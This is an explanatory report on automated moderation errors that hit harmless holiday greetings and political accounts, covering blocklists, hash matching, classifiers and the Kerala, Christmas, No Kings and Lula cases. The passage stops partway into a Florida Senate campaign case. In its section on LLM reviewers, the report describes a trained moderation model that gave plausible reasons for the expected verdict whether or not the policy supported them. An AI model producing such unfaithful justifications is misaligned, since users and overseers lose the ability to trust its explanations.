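# Automated content moderation errors on harmless political and holiday posts

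## How platforms flag posts automatically, and what counts as a mistake

In September 2026, Facebook removed a greeting for Nabi Day, the birthday of the Prophet Muhammad, from the official page of the chief minister of Keralam (Kerala), a state in southern India, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Posts From Keralam CMO Facebook Page Removed* (2026). Facebook's owner, Meta, restored the post after a complaint. The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that Meta attributed the removal to a technical error.

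Content moderation is the enforcement of a platform's rules on what its users post. Large platforms automate most of it, and AI is only one of many techniques for doing so, according to Tech Policy Press's *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. In the first half of 2025, automated systems made 19.3 million (81 per cent) of the 23.8 million removals of posts and other items from Facebook in the European Union, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). TikTok reported that in the second half of that year its automated systems acted on 93.8 per cent of violating content with no prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

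### From upload to decision

According to Meta, when someone posts on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or Threads, software checks the post against the company's rules, called the Community Standards, and in most cases decides immediately whether it breaks them. Human reviewers handle the rest, such as posts whose sentiment is unclear or whose pictures make sense only in context. Software ranks these posts for review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

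*How enforcement technology works* (Meta, 2022) divides the machine stage into two parts. A model predicts, for instance, that a photograph is violent and graphic. A separate enforcement system then acts on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it (showing it to fewer people) or sending it to a reviewer. The company can therefore change what happens to a post without changing the model. Reviewers' decisions, including their habitual mistakes, become training examples for the models.

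When software deletes a post outright, no person reviews it first. An appeal may lead to human review, but not always. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a case in which Meta's systems removed a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both based on a machine score and without human review. The Board is an independent body of human rights experts that rules on Meta's decisions.

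### The detectors

Platforms often begin with a blocklist, which stops any post that contains a given word, links to a given site or comes from a given internet address. Blocklists are inexpensive, but *Common Automation Models*, a primer from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, advises using them only for simple, clear rules. Meta draws up its slur lists by country or region. *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* explains that the company's local teams study how people use a word, how common it is on the platform and what it means locally. Even a carefully researched list, used alone, doesn't account for the sentence around a word. A Diwali greeting that jokes about letting off "atom bombs", a popular firecracker, would match a list of weapon terms. A campaign's links may also be blocked if it uses the same link-shortening service as fraudsters. Platforms also keep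 allowlists, which shield accounts such as those of politicians, news outlets and government bodies from automatic action, or require a closer look before any penalty.

Media matching finds copies of files that a platform has already judged. The platform converts each judged file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hash of every new upload. An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it matches only perfect copies. A perceptual hash gives similar files similar strings, so it also catches resized copies and screenshots, but it sometimes matches pictures that merely look alike. Meta illustrates the difficulty with three images: a false health headline, a screenshot of it, and a near-identical version in which two changed words make the headline true. The company concedes that overly aggressive matching will remove millions of posts that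 break no rule. Festival greetings are hard to match correctly because people share the same few pictures with different words on top. If someone writes an insult over a stock photograph of a lamp and a reviewer adds the result to the bank of forbidden images, a loose match could also flag posts that only wish people a happy Diwali.

A wrong entry in the bank causes wrongful removals even when the matching is perfect. A human reviewer at Meta mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to the bank, and the system removed copies of it across the platform. The Oversight Board found that 215 users appealed and 98 per cent of the appeals succeeded, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

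Platforms use classifiers to check new posts that match no earlier copy. People label a large sample of past posts as breaking a rule or not, and the model learns to approximate their labels. It then scores each new post by the estimated likelihood of a violation, and the platform sets a threshold above which the system acts or sends the post to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but takes down more harmless posts. Meta lowered its thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza at the start of the war in 2023, across its rules on hate speech, graphic content, incitement and bullying, and the Board describes the result as a drastic removal of posts that broke no rule.

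Many classifier errors happen because harmless posts resemble ones that break the rules. TSPA's primer gives the example of Facebook's software mistaking pictures of onions for nude body parts. A nudity classifier on Instagram removed a Brazilian breast-cancer awareness picture with "Breast Cancer" written in Portuguese across the top, although Meta's rules allow nudity for that purpose. After the Board took up the case, Meta improved its reading of text in images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the system would previously have removed. A classifier could easily mistake the red powder on people in Holi photographs for blood. Text classifiers can make similar mistakes. TSPA lists very negative sentiment combined with the name of a religion as a possible sign of hate speech, but a politician's post condemning an attack on worshippers during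 a feast would have both features.

Spam systems look mainly at how an account behaves rather than at what it posts. Meta limits how fast an account can repeat an action, to keep out bots. Its *Spam* rule forbids posting at very high frequencies and permits restrictions at lower frequencies when there are other indicators, such as repetitive content. Meta's *Inauthentic sharing* policy reduces the reach of pages that push the same content at high rates through many seemingly unrelated accounts. A party whose two hundred local branches all post the leader's New Year greeting at midnight does something very similar, as does a person who pastes one greeting into forty groups. Under the measures in Meta's *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025), accounts that fill their captions with hashtags reach only their own followers and earn no money from their posts, so hashtags can also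 count against a greeting. Account-security checks can make mistakes too, because a campaign team that shares one login across several phones and towns can look like someone using a stolen password.

In the EU figures, spam accounted for 10.9 million of the 23.8 million removals, and software made more than 99 per cent of the spam removals. The automated share was about 15 per cent for bullying and harassment and 11 per cent for violence and incitement. A mass greeting is therefore most likely to be caught by the spam rule, which Meta enforces with the least human involvement.

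Users can also report posts. Reports once took up the vast majority of reviewers' time, according to Meta, but software now handles some of them, acting or declining to act when it can analyse the post. Opponents report harmless campaign posts simply because they dislike them, and sometimes they organise to do so. Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Fourth Quarter 2022* (2023) covered three networks that the company had taken down for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and mass reporting, in which people work together to file abusive complaints.

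The newest detector does the job of the human reviewer. An LLM reviewer is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that receives the rules and the post together and returns a verdict. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, set out the version they trained at Meta on three of the company's rule-enforcement tasks. The input joins an instruction, the written policy and the post, and it can include the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model works through the policy step by step, writes out its reasoning and ends with true or false. The system also computes a probability and acts when

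P(violation | instruction, policy, post) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold, which engineers set on test data to reach, for example, a target precision.

When Liu and colleagues rewarded such a model only for the correct final answer, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, leaving little besides the verdict. When they first trained it on worked examples, the explanations kept their structure, but the model gave plausible reasons for the expected answer whether or not the policy supported them. Its probability scores also clustered near zero and one, because the written reasoning had usually settled the answer before the model gave a score. This makes a threshold less useful for separating clear cases from uncertain ones. The team got more usable scores by averaging over several sampled chains of reasoning, and improved the explanations by grading them against a rubric.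 For a user whose greeting has disappeared, a fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the system applied the rule correctly.

Moderation systems struggle with context even when they are given the written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited how these systems handle slurs that the insulted group has reclaimed. No system reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that meaning depends on context, time and intention, which written rules cannot supply. The harmless posts most exposed to this problem are affectionate insults between friends on a holiday and candidates' jokes mocking their own party.

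### From human decisions to automated ones

Facebook's staff originally reviewed posts one at a time. In *How We Review Content* (2020), the company called technology the biggest change in its moderation. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, by late 2023 the company's software found more than 90 per cent of the content it acted on, in most categories, before any user reported it.

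In a paper on automation dating from after mid-2024, the Oversight Board concluded that machines now made most moderation decisions and that their share would keep growing. It distinguished rule-based tools, which flag certain words or block repeat offenders, from AI tools that look for patterns and adapt. The Board accepted that platforms could not manage the volume without automation, and that it works for much of the job. But it worried that automation can repeat a training set's bias or a single reviewer's mistake across every matching post, leaving little time for anyone to step in. Violations can also accumulate quickly enough to get an account disabled. The Board thought generative AI might interpret meaning better and explain decisions to users.

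In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderation contractors and more on tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta promised to switch only where the new system consistently beat the old one in testing, and to keep people in charge of writing the rules and of final appeals against disabled accounts. Later that year, language models were handling half of the requests that had previously gone to human reviewers, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Social Media Today reported that Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900.

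Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company's automated systems often take down posts they should leave up, particularly in languages other than English, while Meta maintains that the models make fewer mistakes than people (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed Meta's plan in March but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). The Board now has early, confidential access to Meta's system for a study it announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

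### What happens to a flagged post

Meta groups its enforcement actions into three types: remove, reduce and inform. It can remove single posts or whole pages and groups. A removal can also add a strike to the account, and strikes can lead to posting restrictions or a disabled account. Reducing means showing a post to fewer people, and informing means adding a label or a warning screen. Advertisements go through a separate, mostly automatic review, and rejected ones do not run.

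Users generally learn of removals, account restrictions and rejected advertisements because the platform notifies them or something stops working. Labels and warning screens are visible on the post. Facebook and Instagram also alert some people before they publish if a post might break a rule, which gives them a chance to edit it. During 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered these alerts.

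Reduced reach is much easier to miss than removal, because the author can still see the post and a disappointing number of likes has many possible causes. The Oversight Board has criticised Meta for demoting posts without explanation. In one case, the restriction was only partly visible. Meta restored a video of hostages whom Hamas took from Israel and put it behind a warning screen, which also kept it out of recommendations. European law is stricter on paper. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for demotions as well as removals, except for deceptive high-volume commercial content.

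Meta cautions that a demotion in its EU figures does not necessarily mean a post broke a rule. Those figures include about 497,000 demotions for nudity and sexual activity in six months, all automated. Under Meta's *Content posted by repeat violators of our policies*, several recent violations reduce the distribution of an account's later posts, so uncorrected wrong removals could also shrink the audience for next year's holiday greeting.

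### What counts as a mistake

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 posts, of which 100 break a rule. The prevalence of violations is then 1 per cent.

| | System acts | System leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post breaks a rule | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Post is harmless | 40 (false positives) | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a harmless post that the system acts on as if it broke a rule. A false negative is a violation it leaves alone. Precision is the share of actions that were correct, here 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system wrongly acted on, here 40 out of 9,900, or 0.4 per cent. Both percentages reflect the same 40 mistakes, so a company or its critics can quote whichever supports their case. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta began publishing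 global figures for what it calls enforcement precision.

The table takes for granted that everyone agrees which posts are harmless. Much of the argument over wrong removals is about something else.

The clearest kind of mistake is when the system misapplies a rule. The removal of the breast-cancer picture was a false positive in the strict sense, because Meta's own standards permitted the picture. The removals after Meta lowered its thresholds in 2023 were the same kind of mistake, though Meta had knowingly accepted a higher risk of them.

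A rule can also be too broad. Meta removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot", because its bullying policy barred negative claims about a person's character. The Oversight Board found that the removal might well fit a strict reading of the policy but overturned it as a disproportionate limit on expression. Flagging this comment would count as correct in a classifier's precision score, so better software cannot fix this kind of error. Meta would have to rewrite the rule or its exceptions.

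The remaining possibility is that the law required the removal, or that a court or another public authority ordered it. EU member states sent Meta 1,965 orders to act against Facebook content in the first half of 2025, 744 of them from Germany. Meta reports restrictions under local law separately from enforcement of its own rules, in documents such as its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. But it checks content against its own rules first and considers the legal demand only if the content passes, so a post that an official complained about can end up in the statistics as an ordinary violation. Meta follows the same order when users report illegal content. In the broadest category of those reports, it removed 39,239 items under its own rules and restricted only 4,801 as unlawful.

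A removed post looks much the same from the outside whichever of these happened. When Facebook posts critical of Keralam's chief minister disappeared in August 2026, Meta blamed an upgrade to an AI system and denied any outside interference, according to the Malayalam-language outlet Manorama News (2026). The users who wrote the posts had little means of checking that explanation.

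## Cases of holiday posts flagged by mistake

In September 2026, Facebook removed two posts from the page of the Keralam Chief Minister's Office. One was a Nabi Day greeting, and the other announced an allowance for community health workers, known as ASHA workers, for Onam, the state's harvest festival. Mathrubhumi reported the removals on 4 September. The next day, the office wrote to Meta and India's federal IT ministry, asking for the posts to be restored and for an explanation, which it said IT law required Meta to give.

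Meta restored both posts within hours of the letters, according to Onmanorama's *Meta restores deleted posts on CM's official Facebook page* (2026). Manorama News reported the restoration at 8.53 that evening. The posts were therefore missing for most of a day, or longer if Mathrubhumi did not notice the removal right away.

None of the main English-language reports, including NDTV's *Meta Restores Kerala Chief Minister Office's Facebook Posts After Outrage*, quotes the greeting or names a rule that Facebook cited against it. The Chief Minister's office asked Meta whether software or a person had removed the posts. Meta reportedly blamed a technical error, which is consistent with either.

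Nabi Day and Onam both fell in late August in 2026, so if the office posted its greeting on the day, more than a week passed before anyone reported it missing. Since Facebook checks posts on upload, a removal that late would be weak evidence that something prompted a second check, such as a user's report, a legal demand or new software scanning old posts. This inference fails if the greeting disappeared earlier and nobody noticed.

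The two posts, a religious greeting and a payment notice, also had little in common, and a text classifier would have had to misread both. It would be less of a coincidence if a fault affected the whole page or something both posts shared, such as a template with the chief minister's portrait. Meta has confirmed neither explanation.

### The August removals

Three weeks earlier, Facebook had removed news posts about the same politician, V. D. Satheesan of the Congress party. Malayalam news channels reported that more than 20 updates were gone, according to The News Minute's *Ramesh Chennithala says neither govt nor police requested Meta to remove news*. The channels included Reporter TV and Kairali News, the mouthpiece of the opposition Communist Party of India (Marxist). Much of the missing coverage was about the arrests, over the drug MDMA, of members of Congress's youth wing and a person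 who claimed to be Satheesan's social media coordinator. The leader of the opposition, Pinarayi Vijayan, said that Facebook had also removed his own post about that person's arrest.

The opposition alleged that Satheesan was behind the removals. He denied having any influence over Meta and pointed out that posts praising him had also been removed. According to Mathrubhumi's English edition, his examples were a speech by the Archbishop of Thiruvananthapuram about Satheesan's work for fishermen and a post by the Kerala Catholic Bishops' Council.

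Meta gave conflicting explanations for the removals. The News Minute reports that the company first told news organisations it had acted on legal requests and India's IT rules, and later called the removals a glitch. Meta gave its fullest account of the glitch on 15 August, after the state police's cyber wing asked for an explanation. According to Kerala Kaumudi's *Facebook posts disappear across states, Meta attributes removals to technical error*, Meta's nodal officer, its official contact for Indian law enforcement, blamed an error during an update to the company's AI software. The officer also said that posts had disappeared in several states, that nobody had directed the removals, and that Meta had restored everything.

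When Reporter TV filed a grievance, Meta gave a different answer, saying it had acted on "local legal requirements, rather than due to a technical error". The Malayalam daily Siraj reported the company's explanation under a headline saying that Meta had withdrawn the news because of complaints. Since the reply rules out a technical error, Meta probably sent it after the glitch explanation was circulating. On 22 August, another Malayalam daily, Madhyamam, reported Meta's statement that neither the state government nor the chief minister had asked for the removals.

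"Complaints" here could mean anything from user reports to a private person's legal notice or a police demand. The last statement clears the state government and the chief minister but leaves out the federal government, courts, police in other states and private complainants. Kerala's home minister, Ramesh Chennithala, separately denied that the state's police had asked for anything, officially or unofficially.

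The software explanation has some support. It accounts for removals in several states and for the removal of friendly posts along with hostile ones. A chief minister protecting his reputation would hardly have asked for friendly posts to be removed. Platforms have rules against selling drugs, and a misconfigured classifier enforcing them could mistake a news card about an MDMA arrest for drug content, though Meta has not named a classifier. *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information*, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes a similar case involving medicines, in which Instagram restricted an abortion hotline that gave information about obtaining medication legally but did not sell any. A drug classifier would not explain the removal of an archbishop's speech about fishing, however.

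Press reports also group together posts that Facebook may have removed for different reasons. The update could have caused the removal of some of the twenty-odd news cards and a complaint the removal of others, in which case Meta's two answers might both be true, but of different posts. Checking this would require a list of the affected posts with the notice sent for each.

### Could a legal demand explain the removals?

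India has an automated process for taking down posts that is separate from Meta's own rules. Under section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, a platform that ignores an official notice about unlawful content can lose its legal immunity for what users post. Since February 2026, platforms have had three hours to comply with these notices. Officials send many of them through Sahyog, a government web portal launched in 2024. Meta has connected its systems to the portal, which lets those systems remove flagged posts without separate human review, according to an Indian Express report summarised by Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site.

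Published counts differ. The Indian Express reported around 195,000 blocking orders between March and July 2026, about 80,000 of them to Facebook. The government's press office counted around 298,000 web addresses sent for takedown over the same months, and attributed 82 per cent of them to state governments. Meta acknowledges in its transparency reporting that local law in a few countries requires it to restrict content automatically and at scale. The Wire, citing The Hindu, reports that India is now one of them.

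So a legal demand could technically cause a greeting to be wrongly removed without a classifier or anyone at Meta reading it. An official might flag the wrong address, or software might apply a valid demand to the wrong item. In March 2026, when Satheesan was still leader of the opposition, Kerala's police asked Meta to remove obnoxious comments under a clip of an interview with him. Meta took down the whole video, as the state's chief electoral officer explained in Onmanorama's *EC says Meta removed Satheesan interview 'by mistake'* (2026).

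The messages shown to users don't always distinguish these routes. A Meta employee quoted in The News Minute's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* said that posts restricted after official notices had not broken the Community Standards, and that users who do break them get a different message naming the rule. But in July 2026 Facebook briefly blocked a video in which the prime minister, Narendra Modi, addressed students about leaked exam papers, and viewers saw the message "The attached media isn't available in your region due to a legal request." Meta then said it had removed the video in error, according to The Wire's *Government Summons Meta's Global Head of Public Policy*.

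The message was wrong unless an authority had asked Facebook to block the prime minister. According to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News, unnamed government sources called Meta's explanation unreasonable, and the IT ministry summoned the company's head of global policy, Joel Kaplan, who apologised to the minister. Alt News noted that Meta never publicly explained what the glitch was. In May, Meta had also blocked a reel of the Congress politician Rahul Gandhi with Tamil Nadu's chief minister, C. Joseph Vijay, citing the IT rules. It restored the reel after criticism, and the ministry attributed the block to an internal error at Meta.

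These incidents weaken the case that there was a legal demand in Kerala, because Meta's systems can evidently produce a legal notice by mistake. The reply to Reporter TV may have been a standard answer from support staff who saw a legal code on the file. Full restoration also makes a valid order less likely, since Meta would normally have to keep such posts blocked. Neither point is proof, because a company might reverse itself over a defective demand or an embarrassing row and describe either as a technical error.

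A restriction under Indian law usually hides a post only in India, while a removal under the Community Standards usually deletes it everywhere. Knowing whether people abroad could still see the posts would therefore have helped show which had happened, but the press reports describe the greeting only as removed.

Alt News came closer to identifying what flagged a post in its own dispute with Instagram. Instagram repeatedly removed a post that mentioned Burhan Wani, a Kashmiri militant, and the post stayed up only after Alt News deleted his name. This suggests a list of forbidden words, but Meta has not answered Alt News's question about whether one exists. An ordinary user can run the same test by changing one thing in a removed post and posting it again. The chief minister's office did not need to do this because a letter got its posts restored.

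Facebook removed the greeting and the allowance notice, then restored them and admitted a mistake. It remains unproven whether the August and September errors had the same cause, whether a complaint or legal notice triggered either one, and whether a person was involved. No direct evidence supports the claim that someone removed posts to protect Satheesan, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Facebook's removal of his own office's greeting in September.

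### Christmas and Independence Day

Earlier holiday cases come from other parts of the moderation system, such as ad review, which at Meta is mostly automatic and happens before an advertisement runs. A Christmas advertisement by Mark Strahl, a Conservative member of Canada's parliament, failed this review under a rule against discrimination. Such rules are meant partly to stop advertisers from excluding or demeaning people because of their religion. The system may have treated the mention of a religious festival as religious targeting, but this is a guess based on the rule and the result. A rejected Christmas advertisement doesn't reach its audience, and a correction after 25 December is of little use to the advertiser.

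In December 2020, Facebook put a "missing context" label on posts that said "Merry Christmas". The label is part of its fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations such as the American site Lead Stories rate particular claims. Software then applies each rating to other posts it identifies as copies. In this case, the software matched the greetings incorrectly and gave them a rating meant for something else.

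The label came from media matching rather than a classifier, so no threshold for misleading content needed changing. Nobody had judged "Merry Christmas" to be misleading, and the rating may well have been sound for the post the fact-checker read. The fix is to tighten the match or detach the label from the wrong copies. Until someone does so, the label can keep spreading with each new greeting. A label is milder than a removal because the post stays up, but it tells the author's friends and relatives that the author has shared something misleading.

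Facebook also put an image of Santa Claus with the baby Jesus behind the warning screen it uses for pictures that some people may find disturbing. The most likely cause is an image classifier that misread the picture. A nativity scene contains no obvious trigger, but classifiers sometimes fail for reasons people can't see. A loose match to a picture in Facebook's bank of flagged images or a reviewer's mistake would produce the same screen, so the cause can't be identified from the screen alone.

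In the run-up to 4 July 2018, the Liberty County Vindicator, a local newspaper in Texas, posted the US Declaration of Independence on Facebook in daily instalments. The first nine went up without trouble, but Facebook removed the tenth and told the paper that the post violated its hate speech standards. The passage accuses King George III of setting "merciless Indian Savages" on the inhabitants of the frontier, and the managing editor, Casey Stinnett, guessed that this phrase was the cause. Facebook restored the post within about a day and apologised.

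Stinnett believed the removal was automated, reasoning that a human reviewer would have recognised the text and left it up. Many retellings present this as fact. Facebook called the removal a mistake but did not say it was automated. The company also mentioned the millions of reports it processes each week, so a reader may have reported the post and a human reviewer may have removed it in haste.

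Either an automated system or a human reviewer could plausibly have flagged the post. A word list or text classifier would react to "savages" next to the name of an ethnic group. But the sentence does demean Native Americans, and a reviewer who saw only that extract, without the title or date, could have applied the rule literally. The post is acceptable because a newspaper was reproducing a founding document for a national holiday, which the sentence alone doesn't show. The case is therefore good evidence that Facebook's process missed the context, but weaker evidence that a machine made the mistake.

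### Whose cases reach the press

Nearly all of these cases involve someone with easy access to journalists, such as a chief minister, a member of parliament or a newspaper. That is partly because the press is more likely to report a politician's missing greeting than an ordinary user's. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 holiday posts, 10 of them by officials and 990 by everyone else. If the press covers half of the officials' cases and one in 500 of the others, readers will see about five stories about officials and two about ordinary users. Officials would account for 1 per cent of the errors but roughly 70 per cent of the coverage. These numbers are invented, but any large gap between the two rates of coverage would cause a similar distortion.

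The same problem affects any attempt to infer political bias from a list of cases. In Kerala, opposition channels had reason to count missing posts that criticised the chief minister, Satheesan had reason to look for missing posts that praised him, and both found some. To tell whether the error affected one side more, someone would need every post that the faulty system removed and a comparable set that it left up. Even if most of the listed posts came from one side, that could simply be because that side was posting more about a drug case that week.

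Publicity also changes the outcome, so the time to correction in a famous case is a poor guide to the usual wait. In several cases EFF documented, accounts came back only after journalists drew attention to them. The Kerala posts returned within hours after a chief minister's office wrote to the company and a federal ministry. The same office also made a quieter request to Meta to make its Instagram page available, and Satheesan said in August that the company still hadn't resolved the matter after two months.

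Press reports also tend to miss cases where a platform reduces a post's reach, because the user has nothing to screenshot. Some users told EFF that platforms had reduced their reach without meaningful notice, but an individual user can seldom prove it.

The list of confirmed mistakes is also biased towards incidents in which the company chose to apologise, because journalists can report an error with confidence once the platform admits it. Other cases remain allegations. Ashutosh Ranka, a leader of the Cockroach Janta Party protest movement, told reporters that Meta had restricted four of his videos in India, one of them about food. He suspects government involvement. The restriction on the food video might have been a false positive or a response to a legal notice, or the video might be less innocent than he described. Without a published order or an admission from Meta, the case cannot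 be classed as either a confirmed legal restriction or a confirmed mistake.

Case reports can prove that a kind of failure happens. The Christmas labels, for example, show that a matching system can attach a fact-check to a greeting. Case reports cannot show how often this happens, because calculating a rate also requires the number of harmless holiday posts the system handled correctly, and news stories don't cover those.

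## Cases of political accounts and campaigns restricted by mistake

Most of the holiday cases concerned a single post or advertisement, but in autumn 2026 Meta's systems restricted whole accounts that political campaigns relied on, during Brazil's presidential election and the run-up to the US midterms. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes three cases: the protest coalition No Kings, the re-election campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and a Senate candidate in Florida. Each time, Meta blamed errors in its systems.

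### No Kings, 17 October

No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Donald Trump, held its fourth national day of action on Saturday 17 October, with thousands of events meant to encourage early voting. Its Instagram account went offline at about 1.30 p.m. Eastern time. The public could see the account again after about 90 minutes, but the coalition couldn't post until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

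Just after 6 p.m., Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, apologised and called the suspension an error. He said accounts that post, share or comment very frequently can trigger automated systems. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours, apart from livestreaming to thousands of people.

The next day Stone gave a different explanation, quoted in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta's engineers had found that the spike was mainly in how much the account was reading. Its network security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, going through profiles, posts and hashtags. The tool's activity had risen to about four times its previous volume, in intense bursts. This looked like bot traffic, so Meta's automated protections took the account offline.

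Stone's revised explanation is consistent with the coalition's objection, since an account can read a great deal while posting very little. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) makes the order of events unclear by placing the coalition's complaint that the explanation did not "add up" after the account of the Claude tool. Legum's fuller quotation shows that the coalition was responding to the earlier claim about frequent posting. The coalition was still dissatisfied after the revised explanation, and sent two letters to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking for public answers.

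Such a system works much like Meta's spam limits. It counts an account's requests and compares the total with a limit, which may be the same for everyone or depend on the account's history. Suppose an organiser's software normally looks up 500 posts and profiles an hour to see who is tagging the coalition. On the day of action, supporters post four times as much, so the software makes 2,000 requests an hour. If the limit is 1,500, the account exceeds it only on that day. Apart from the fourfold rise, these numbers are invented, and Meta has not published its limit.

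A bot harvesting personal data would produce the same surge in requests, and so might a thief who had just taken over the account. Meta can't distinguish these from a successful protest by request counts alone. It could raise the limit, but more real bots would get through. It could also relax the limit for known civic groups or on announced dates, but someone would have to maintain the list of groups and dates. Without such an exception, mistakes will tend to cluster on the days of rallies, debates and voting deadlines, when campaigns are busiest and an outage does the most harm.

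The penalty also did not suit the suspected behaviour. If a tool was reading data too quickly, Meta could have slowed or blocked its requests and left the coalition's page visible. Suspending the account hid its posts about early voting, which were unrelated to the traffic. A better classifier for political speech would not have prevented this error, because no classifier had assessed the posts.

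### Lula's campaign and the electoral court

Meta disabled the advertising account of President Lula's campaign in Brazil on 23 September, less than two weeks before the first round of voting, according to *President Lula campaign says Meta blocked its ad account* (Ribeiro, 2026). By the next evening, the campaign had appealed to Meta and asked it to restore the account within six hours, according to *Meta restringe anúncios de Lula a 10 dias do 1º turno* (Luiz, 2026). Meta later acknowledged that technical errors had temporarily taken some of Lula's advertisements offline.

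On 4 October Lula won 45 per cent of the vote and his right-wing opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, won 47 per cent, which sent them to a runoff on 25 October. Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court on 10 October. The court gave Meta 48 hours to explain the restrictions on Lula's posts, according to Estadão Conteúdo's *TSE determina que Meta esclareça em 48h restrições a posts de Lula* (2026).

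Beyond its complaints about advertising, the campaign alleged that Meta had limited the promotion of Lula's Instagram profile, kept it out of searches and restricted the sharing of some posts. It also argued that moderators disproportionately removed his supporters' posts while leaving up posts that promoted Bolsonaro or questioned the integrity of the election. *Brazilian court orders Meta to prove Lula and Bolsonaro get equal treatment* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, describes these allegations. Digital rights groups, including the Brazilian non-profit CTRL+Z, supported the allegations.

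On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. A majority of the judges had backed the order by 17 October, according to Agência Brasil's *Eleições* (2026).

Meta responded on 16 October by explaining the incidents one by one, Savarese (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*. One fault had frozen view counts on Instagram's short videos in more than 100 countries, although Instagram still distributed the videos normally. Another had stopped advertisers for a day from turning existing Instagram posts into advertisements in one of Meta's tools. The company attributed other problems to strict anti-fraud measures and compliance with regulations.

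Meta also conceded that some users of its AI tool could still generate images of Bolsonaro for a day after the tool had stopped producing images of Lula, because of a loophole involving first names and candidates' electoral numbers. It isn't obvious which candidate this helped, because people can use such images to mock a politician as easily as to praise one. Meta did not explain why its software had recommended Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels to users, a practice the electoral court had ruled illegal.

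The same day, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported on internal messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that restrictions had hindered Lula's accounts compared with Bolsonaro's. According to Folha, the engineers spoke of technical failures. Ferguson (2026), in *Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate’s Instagram Page?*, makes the much stronger claim that employees accused the company of suppressing Lula's campaign. The messages are good evidence of unequal treatment, but they don't show that anyone intended it.

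On 19 October, a judge gave Meta another 24 hours to provide information after it missed a 72-hour deadline, according to Correio do Brasil's *TSE exige informações da Meta sobre campanhas eleitorais* (2026). Lula's campaign told the court the same day that Meta was ignoring the order, Fonseca reported in *Lula Campaign Says Meta Defies Court Order* (2026).

According to the Al Jazeera report, the court had already doubled the fine to a million reais a day, but according to MercoPress' *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court* (2026), the increase applies only if Meta fails to show that it has complied. By 3 November, according to Wallace, the court had still not decided whether to fine Meta at all, so the original and doubled amounts are both threatened penalties.

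On 20 October Meta told the court that it had complied. Its filing listed 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review any automatic block or limit on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours. Savarese (2026), in *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*, reports that Meta again denied political bias.

The promise addresses the complaint of 23 September fairly well, because two hours is shorter than the six the campaign had asked for. But it covers only the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts, so it would not have helped a supporter whose post disappeared or a candidate for any other office. The automatic block also stays in place until a person reviews it. The No Kings page was invisible for about 90 minutes, so its whole outage could have fallen within the two-hour limit.

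Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied, partly because it had not explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. They also argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's technical explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and complained that Meta had treated it unfairly too. On 14 October, federal prosecutors had separately opened an inquiry into account takedowns, and they filed a civil suit against Meta a week later.

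### The Florida Senate candidate

Angie Nixon, a Democratic member of Florida's House of Representatives, was running for the US Senate against the Republican Ashley Moody. On the evening of 27 October, a week before election day, her campaign held a rally in Kissimmee, in a county with a large Puerto Rican population. While the campaign was posting from the rally, Instagram suspended "Latinos Con Angie", the campaign's account for reaching Latino voters.

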